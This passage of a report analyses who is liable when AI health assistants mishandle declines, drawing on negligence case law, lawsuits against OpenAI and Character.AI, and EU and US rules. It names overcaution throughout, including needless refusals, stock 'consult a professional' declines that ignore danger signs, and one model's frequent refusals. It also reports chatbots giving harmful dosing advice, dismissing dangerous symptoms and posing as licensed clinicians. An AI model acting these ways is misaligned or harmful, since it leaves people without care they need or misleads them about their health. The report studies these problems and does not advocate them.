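Without linked records, the developer has to contact people, and a small random sample isn't enough. In the illustrative calculation, bare advice left 8 of 500 people without the care they needed. A random sample of 100 would have about a one in six chance of missing all 8, which would make the assistant look safe. Contacting the 100 people with flagged cases takes the same effort and should find about 7 of the 8, if they all reply.

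## Who is liable when a decline is mishandled?

Following up declined cases can show how many people were harmed, but it doesn't determine who is liable. Current lawsuits over chatbot health advice mainly concern answers people received, not declines. Someone harmed by a decline would therefore have to rely on rules that courts developed for doctors, laboratories and manufacturers. Some of those rules are settled, some apply only by analogy, and they vary by country and US state.

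### What a claimant has to prove

Most claims over careless harm are for *negligence*. The U.S. District Court for the District of South Carolina's *Belser v. Quest Diagnostics, Inc* (2020) lists four things that a claimant has to prove:

1. **Duty.** The defendant had to take reasonable care towards the claimant.
2. **Breach.** The defendant did something careless, or failed to do what a careful person would have done.
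3. **Causation.** The injury would not have happened without the breach and was a foreseeable result of it.
4. **Damage.** The claimant suffered an injury or loss.

These requirements are settled. When someone goes without care, causation is often the hardest to prove, because the claimant has to show what would have happened if that person had received it. The usual standard is "more likely than not", meaning a probability above 50%.

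That standard can leave a seriously ill patient without compensation. In the English case *Gregg v Scott*, a doctor wrongly judged a man's lump harmless, and the delay in treating his cancer cut his chance of survival from 42% to 25%. The patient lost in the House of Lords in 2005 because prompt treatment would probably not have cured him.

Some US states compensate the lost chance itself. In *Matsuyama v. Birnbaum* (2008), a Massachusetts jury put a man's chance of survival at 37.5% when his doctor first missed his stomach cancer. The jury valued the full damages for his death at $875,000, so the award for the lost chance was 37.5% of that, or about $328,000. California's appeal courts have rejected this approach, and many of the suits against OpenAI are in that state.

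### Five ways to mishandle a decline

| What went wrong | Example | Hardest point to prove |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant answered when it should have declined | It plans how someone can cut down their epilepsy drug | The advice caused the harm |
| It declined needlessly | It refuses a routine question about a missed pill | The company had a duty to answer |
| The person took the decline as reassurance | "I can't assess this photo" sounds like "nothing to worry about" | The wording was careless |
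| The decline gave no route to care | It tells someone with chest pain to "consult a professional" | A better reply would have changed what they did |
| Nobody picked up the hand-over | A summary sits in a clinic's inbox overnight | Who was responsible at the time |

The weakest claim is probably one over a needless decline. People generally have no legal duty to help a stranger, and a company that offers a general assistant hasn't promised to answer every question.

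The law makes an exception for people who rely on a known source of help. In *Wilmington General Hospital v. Manlove* (Delaware, 1961), parents took a sick baby to an emergency ward. The nurse turned them away because another doctor was already treating the baby, and suggested bringing the baby to the hospital's clinic the next day. The baby died that afternoon. The court held that a private hospital could be liable for refusing an unmistakable emergency if the family had relied on its custom of treating emergencies. A developer that advertises its assistant for urgent health questions might invite similar reliance, but a court would have to extend the rule a long way to cover software.

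If someone took a decline as reassurance, the dispute would be about whether the developer should have foreseen that mistake. The claimant could point to the patients who interpreted an uncertain genetic variant as good news. The developer could reply that those patients had received a test result, not a message from a chatbot.

### Unreported results and bad telephone advice

Courts have dealt with most of these failures when humans committed them. In *Stanley v. McCarver* (2004), a nurse had a chest X-ray for a new job. The radiologist reported an abnormality to the company that had ordered the X-ray, but nobody told her, and she later learned that she had lung cancer. The Arizona Supreme Court held that the radiologist could owe her a duty of care even though she wasn't his patient. A developer therefore can't rely only on the lack of a doctor-patient relationship with its users to avoid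 liability.

In *Darnley v Croydon Health Services* (2018), a London hospital receptionist told a man with a head injury that he would wait four to five hours, when a nurse would have assessed him within about 30 minutes. He left after 19 minutes and suffered permanent brain damage. The UK Supreme Court held the hospital trust liable, because even staff without medical training must take care not to give patients misleading information about when they will be seen. An assistant that wrongly tells someone a nurse will call, or that no help is available until morning, could cause harm in the same way.

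The closest human parallel to an AI assistant saying "consult a professional" is probably *Shannon v. McNulty* (Pennsylvania, 1998). A pregnant woman told her health insurer's telephone nurses that she thought she was in early labour. A nurse told her to call her obstetrician, although he had already dismissed her pain. The baby was born very early and died. The trial judge ended the case against the insurer, but the appeal court revived it, holding that a jury could find the insurer liable for its nurses' advice. So it can be negligent to refer a caller elsewhere while ignoring what she has just reported. However, offering members a nurse line is a clearer promise of care than offering a general AI assistant.

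### *Williams v. Quest Diagnostics*

The best-known case about an indeterminate laboratory result began with a boy in South Carolina who had his first seizures at about four months old. His neurologist suspected Dravet syndrome, a severe epilepsy usually caused by a variant in the gene SCN1A. In December 2006 the boy started taking carbamazepine, which doctors normally avoid in Dravet syndrome. The neurologist considered it the best option because other drugs had failed and the diagnosis was uncertain.

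A geneticist in Atlanta ordered an SCN1A test for a boy from Athena Diagnostics, which Quest later bought. On 30 June 2007, Athena sent him a report of a "variant of unknown significance" by fax and post. The report was in his file, but he couldn't remember reading it. His colleague, who saw the boy twice that summer, said she had never seen it, and the boy's neurologist had no copy on file. By then the doctors were treating the boy for a different suspected disorder. The neurologist kept raising his dose of carbamazepine, and the boy died after a seizure in January 2008, aged two.

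His mother, Amy Williams, learned of the result in 2014, when a genetic counsellor requested the report. Athena had reclassified the variant as disease-causing in 2009 but did not send a corrected report until January 2015. Williams sued in 2016, arguing that research available in 2007, some of it by Athena's staff, already showed the variant was harmful.

Her first obstacle was South Carolina's time limit, which bars malpractice claims six years after the event, even if the patient couldn't have known about the mistake. Her six years had run out in 2013, but the limit covers only claims against licensed health care providers, so the federal judge asked the state's highest court whether a genetic laboratory is one. In *Williams v. Quest Diagnostics, Inc* (2018), four of the five justices answered yes. They reasoned that a laboratory does a core part of a hospital's work when it runs a diagnostic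 test for a treating doctor. Justice Hearn dissented because the providers listed in the law treat patients face to face and patients choose them.

The ruling gave laboratories the status of health care providers, but in this case that helped the laboratory. Williams had only one way left around the six-year limit, which was that it doesn't apply to ordinary administrative mistakes. Her lawyers argued that Athena had simply failed to update a database.

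On 4 November 2020, the federal judge decided the case for Quest without a trial, for several reasons:

- **Causation.** Nothing showed that the neurologist had ever received the report, so a jury could only speculate that different wording would have changed the treatment.
- **Classification.** No reasonable jury could find that Athena was wrong to call the variant uncertain in 2007. Judging the evidence was also professional work rather than a clerical task, so the six-year limit applied.
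- **Laboratory rules.** Williams also claimed that Athena had broken the federal laboratory rules (CLIA), but patients can't sue under them.

Nobody in the case had to pay for the boy's death, and the doctors were not defendants. The DNA Exchange's *What A Mess*, a genetic counsellor's commentary, blames poor communication between the laboratory, the doctors and the mother. It adds that Williams faced about $140,000 in sanctions because her side had deleted or improperly withheld documents.

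The commentary is probably right about the main failure. The lawyers argued at length over the variant's classification, but even a report that called it harmful might have stayed unread in the same file. The case also suggests that a sender that delivers a message to the right office may escape liability even if nobody there acts on it, which is another reason to require that a clinician accept each case.

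### When a developer owes a user a duty

Unlike a doctor's duty to a patient, a developer's duty to a user is still legally unsettled. The most important US ruling so far came in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, which was not about health advice. A mother sued over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had talked extensively with a chatbot. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida refused to dismiss the case. Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide* reports that the judge found the mother had properly alleged a duty to reduce the risk or take enough precautions.

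That ruling decided only that the case could continue. The judge declined to send the ruling to an appeal court early, according to George Mason University's *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026), and the case later settled. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* concludes that courts have not yet imposed a general duty on chatbot companies.

Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports OpenAI's argument, in a case about a mass shooting at Florida State University, that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn. The argument would be weaker in many health cases, because the user's own message may describe the danger.

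Offering help can also create a duty. Under the US doctrine of *negligent undertaking*, someone who takes on a task to protect another person must do it with reasonable care. They can be liable if their carelessness increases the risk or if the other person relied on them. If an assistant promises "a nurse will call you within an hour," the company probably has a duty to arrange that call.

A bare "I can't help with that" gives the person much less reason to expect help, so under this doctrine the least helpful reply may carry the least liability. But if the assistant asks five questions about someone's symptoms before it declines, the person might reasonably assume that it would have mentioned anything alarming, and a court could find that the company had already begun to help. This is an analogy with human helpers, not an established rule for software.

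### Is an assistant a product?

If an assistant is a product, an injured user may be able to sue its maker for a defect without proving carelessness, under a rule called *strict liability*. US courts have traditionally applied this rule to physical goods, not information. In 1991, a federal appeal court in California ruled against two people who had needed liver transplants after relying on a book about wild mushrooms, because the ideas in a book aren't a product. But the court suggested that software might be different if it fails to do what its makers designed it to do.

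In *Garcia*, Character.AI argued that its chatbot was software rather than a tangible good, according to Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about its defects, but not for claims about the ideas or expressions in it. Edwards, Saxon and Harmon (2025), in *Is an AI Chatbot a “Product”?*, also read the ruling as treating the app as a product, while Mondaq's article describes the question as still open. The order's wording supports Edwards and colleagues, but an early ruling by one trial judge doesn't bind other courts.

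When an assistant declines to answer, the sentence "please consult a professional" is probably expression, but the failure to check for danger signs first is closer to a design defect. A claimant would therefore do better to criticise the missing check than the sentence.

### What the current lawsuits allege

Scott Winters, a pastor, nearly died from blood clots in his lungs in July 2025. In Tech Justice Law's *Winters Complaint* (2026), he alleges that GPT-4o diagnosed him with a nervous system disorder and advised him to stay in his recliner, and that his doctors thought immobility had probably caused the clots. He also alleges that GPT-4o called a tenderness in his groin "not something dangerous" hours before the emergency. CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims* reports OpenAI's position that the chatbot isn't intended to replace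 medical professionals.

The complaint also alleges that GPT-4o declined less often and started offering treatment plans as Winters's conversations grew longer. In October 2024, it had advised him to see a healthcare provider about a numb thigh.

Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old woman with epilepsy, died of a seizure in 2026. Her parents allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing her anti-seizure drug, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*. Dupré (2026) reports in *Woman Dies After ChatGPT Coached Her to Decrease Dose of Medication* that ChatGPT had also told her she could cut down another prescribed drug without telling her doctor.

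Two other suits involve drug advice. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice* describes *Turner-Scott*, in which a family alleges that ChatGPT recommended drug doses to a student who died of an overdose. eWeek's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After Teen’s Fatal Overdose* reports that earlier versions of ChatGPT had sometimes refused to answer questions about drug use, while GPT-4o allegedly gave the student more direct guidance. CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis* covers *Rosenthal*, in which a man alleges that ChatGPT helped him choose drugs and doses before he was hospitalized with mental health problems.

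State governments have sued too. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general accuse OpenAI of making unfounded safety claims, with dangerous medical advice among the examples of harm. ArentFox Schiff's *AI in Health Care* describes a Pennsylvania suit alleging that Character.AI's chatbots posed as licensed medical professionals and invented a licence number.

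| Case | Stage, according to the latest reports |
|---|---|
| *Garcia v. Character Technologies* | Survived a motion to dismiss in May 2025, then settled |
| *Turner-Scott v. OpenAI* | Filed in May 2026, pending |
| *Pennsylvania v. Character Technologies* | Filed in May 2026, pending |
| *Winters v. OpenAI* | Filed in July 2026, pending in the coordinated proceeding |
| Eight states against OpenAI | Filed separately on 14 October 2026, pending |
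| *Rosenthal v. OpenAI* | Reported in October 2026, pending |
| Wan family against OpenAI | Filed on 27 October 2026, pending |

Many of the California suits are coordinated in one San Francisco Superior Court proceeding, *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). It started with twelve cases in February 2026, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). Coordination should make the rulings more consistent, but only within that group. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports that a federal judge refused to wait for the state courts in a case about two deaths. The attorneys general have also filed in eight other states.

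### Warnings and terms of use

Manufacturers generally have to warn people about dangers they know of or could have discovered. Winters argues that a warning that ChatGPT can make mistakes was too weak for a chatbot that gives medical advice. His argument is plausible because a standing disclaimer gives users so little information, but he also has to show that a better warning would have changed what he did. If people tend to ignore disclaimers, OpenAI can argue that he would have ignored a longer one too.

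Companies also try to limit their liability in their terms of use. OpenAI has told users in its terms not to treat its output as a substitute for professional advice, and has capped its liability at $100 or the past year's fees, whichever is higher. Courts may not enforce such a cap after a serious injury. In *Tunkl v. Regents* (1963), the California Supreme Court refused to enforce a patient's waiver of the right to sue a hospital for negligence, because he needed its care and couldn't bargain. In Britain, a business can't exclude liability for death or injury caused by its negligence. It is unclear whether California courts would treat a chatbot like a hospital, since people can usually get advice elsewhere.

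### If a clinic provides the assistant

Unlike a developer, a clinic that offers patients an assistant already owes them a duty of care. ArentFox Schiff warns that clinics must supervise the AI tools they authorise and that clinicians who approve AI assessments without using their own judgment risk negligence claims.

A clinic is unlikely to escape liability for a mishandled decline by blaming the software. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal held an airline responsible for wrong fare information given by its website's chatbot, and rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The case involved a small sum and doesn't bind other courts, but the same reasoning would apply to a clinic's website.

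A clinic can still try to recover its costs from the developer, and its contract may say who pays. Its case would be much weaker if it had switched off the developer's emergency warnings. The supplier of the underlying model may also be directly liable to the patient. AI Laws' *What the Megan Garcia case tells us about AI Liability* examines that possibility for Google, which the court in *Garcia* treated as a possible component supplier.

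### New rules in Europe and the United States

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive (Directive 2024/2853) treats software, including AI, as a product. It covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026, while the older rules still apply to earlier ones. It is less clear how courts will treat an assistant that launched before that date but receives constant updates.

Under the directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The claimant doesn't have to prove carelessness but must still show a defect, damage and a causal link. Three other provisions could help someone harmed by a decline:

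- **Evidence.** If a claim is plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. If it doesn't comply, the court presumes a defect.
- **Complexity.** If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court can presume a defect or a causal link that the claimant has shown to be likely.
- **Terms of use.** A company can't use a contract to exclude its liability under the directive.

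The evidence rule covers only evidence that the company has, so a developer that never recorded its declines may have little to disclose. The directive's introductory text also excludes information as such from the definition of a product. A developer may therefore argue that a badly worded decline is only information. The counterargument, as in *Garcia*, is that the defect lies in how the software responds to danger signs.

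US state laws mostly target chatbots that pose as clinicians. Since January 2026, section 4999.9 of California's Business and Professions Code has barred AI systems from implying that their advice comes from a licensed human professional. Illinois and Nevada restricted AI therapy in 2025, and ArentFox Schiff lists newer laws in Delaware and Tennessee.

Winters argues that OpenAI broke section 4999.9 and the ban on practising medicine without a licence, so the court should presume negligence. Section 4999.9 seems a poor fit because his examples describe a chatbot that sounded like a doctor and knew his history, while the Pennsylvania suit alleges that a chatbot gave an invented licence number. His emergency was also in July 2025, before the section took effect.

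These laws do little for someone harmed when an assistant declines to answer, because an assistant that tells a person with chest pain "I'm not a doctor, please consult a professional" doesn't pose as a doctor.

One bill that US senators introduced in 2025, the AI LEAD Act, would classify AI systems as products and let people sue developers in federal court. Another, the RISE Act, would protect developers from many claims when a licensed professional uses their AI, provided the developers publish enough about how it works. A third, the GUARD Act, would have required chatbots, as introduced, to tell users regularly that they don't provide medical services and that users should consult a licensed professional. Repeating that advice could make it even easier to ignore.

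### Who insures autonomous medical AI?

Some makers of narrow medical AI have accepted liability in advance. Digital Diagnostics, which makes the eye-screening system IDx-DR, has malpractice insurance and accepts responsibility for the AI's performance. Doctronic obtained a malpractice policy for its prescription renewals in Utah. Since 2019, American Medical Association policy has called for developers of autonomous clinical AI to accept liability for system failures and misdiagnoses, and to carry suitable insurance.

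This arrangement suits products with a defined task, because an insurer can estimate how often they fail. But it may not cover a mishandled decline. If IDx-DR correctly reports that a photograph is too poor to read and the clinic doesn't refer the patient, the software hasn't misdiagnosed anyone, and the clinic is probably responsible.

General assistants are harder to insure. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. ArentFox Schiff advises health care organisations to check that their policies cover AI claims and to negotiate compensation from vendors.

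### Does liability encourage too many declines or too many answers?

Liability could make assistants too cautious. A harmful answer leaves a written record, while someone harmed by going without care after a decline may never connect that harm to the decline. Suppose 1,000 people ask the same question, and 10 come to harm if the assistant answers but 30 do if it declines. Answering could still lead to more legal claims.

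| | People harmed | Share who win compensation | Payouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | 10 | Half | 5 |
| Decline | 30 | One in 30 | 1 |

In this invented example, declining harms three times as many people as answering but costs the developer a fifth as much. If half of the people harmed by a decline also won compensation, declining would lead to 15 payouts and the developer would have a reason to answer. Current lawsuits do put more pressure on developers over harmful answers than over harmful declines.

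Some remedies claimants seek would increase that pressure. Winters asks the court to order "hard-coded refusals" to questions about diagnosis and treatment, and to make the chatbot end the conversation when someone needs immediate medical help. Automatic refusals might have protected him. But ending the conversation would be dangerous unless the assistant first told the person to call an ambulance, and a ban on all diagnostic questions would also block answers that send people to hospital in time.

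The opposite claim, that developers let their models answer carelessly because they expect to escape liability, fits present behaviour better. Most models rarely refuse medical questions and often answer too soon. Claude Fable 5's many refusals seem to come from a misuse filter rather than fear of lawsuits. OpenAI also launched ChatGPT Health only months after the family of a 16-year-old filed the first wrongful-death suit against the company, which a developer that feared liability above all would be unlikely to do.

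Overcaution is therefore more a future risk than a common fault in today's assistants. Large damages awards for bad answers could quickly make it common, especially if courts treat every decline as safe. Companies would have less reason to use stock refusals to avoid liability if they were held to the same standard of care for declines as for answers.

### A man with chest pain

Suppose a 58-year-old man writes to a general assistant at 9 p.m. He has had pressure in his chest for half an hour, and his left arm aches. The assistant replies only that it can't give medical advice and that he should consult a professional. He decides to call his doctor in the morning. By then, a heart attack has permanently damaged his heart.

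The damage is clear. If the developer owed him a duty, breach would be fairly easy to argue, because his message described classic danger signs and the reply didn't mention urgency. Including an instruction to call an ambulance would have taken the developer almost no effort. ChatGPT Health did well on classic emergencies, so a developer would find it hard to argue that the technology can't recognise them.

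Causation is less certain. The man has to show that he would have sought care if the assistant had told him to, and that earlier treatment would have prevented the damage. Suppose there is a 65% chance that he would have sought care, the rate among London callers whom NHS 111 sent to an emergency department, and a cardiologist estimates a 70% chance that prompt treatment would have worked. Each step is more likely than not, but the chance of both is 0.65 × 0.70, or about 46%. Courts often decide such steps separately, in which case he could win. If a court used the combined figure, he would lose unless its law compensated a lost chance. Evidence about his own behavior, such as having gone straight to hospital with chest pain before, would count for more than the average for other callers.

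| Party | Possible claim | State of the law |
|---|---|---|
| Developer of a general assistant | Negligence for a decline that ignored danger signs | Open, with nurse lines and emergency wards as analogies |
| The same developer | Defective product | Open in the United States; the new EU rules cover software but are untested on declines |
| His clinic, if it provided the assistant | Negligence towards its own patient | The duty is settled; how it applies to a chatbot is largely analogy |
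| A nurse or doctor who accepted the hand-over and did nothing | Malpractice | Settled |
| The man himself | Shared fault for waiting until morning | Settled in many places that it reduces damages |

If the damages were $500,000 and a California jury found the man 20% at fault, he would receive $400,000. The developer would probably argue that he was more than 20% at fault because most adults know that chest pain can be serious. He could reply that he had told the assistant about his chest pain, and that its calm reply made it seem that the pain could wait.

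Suppose the clinic's assistant had answered, "I've sent this to our on-call nurse, who will phone you shortly", and nobody opened the message until 7 a.m. His claim against the clinic would be much stronger, because it had promised to act and given him a good reason to stay at home. The developer might escape liability by showing it had delivered the message, as Athena had with its report, unless it had also agreed to find another nurse if nobody accepted the case.
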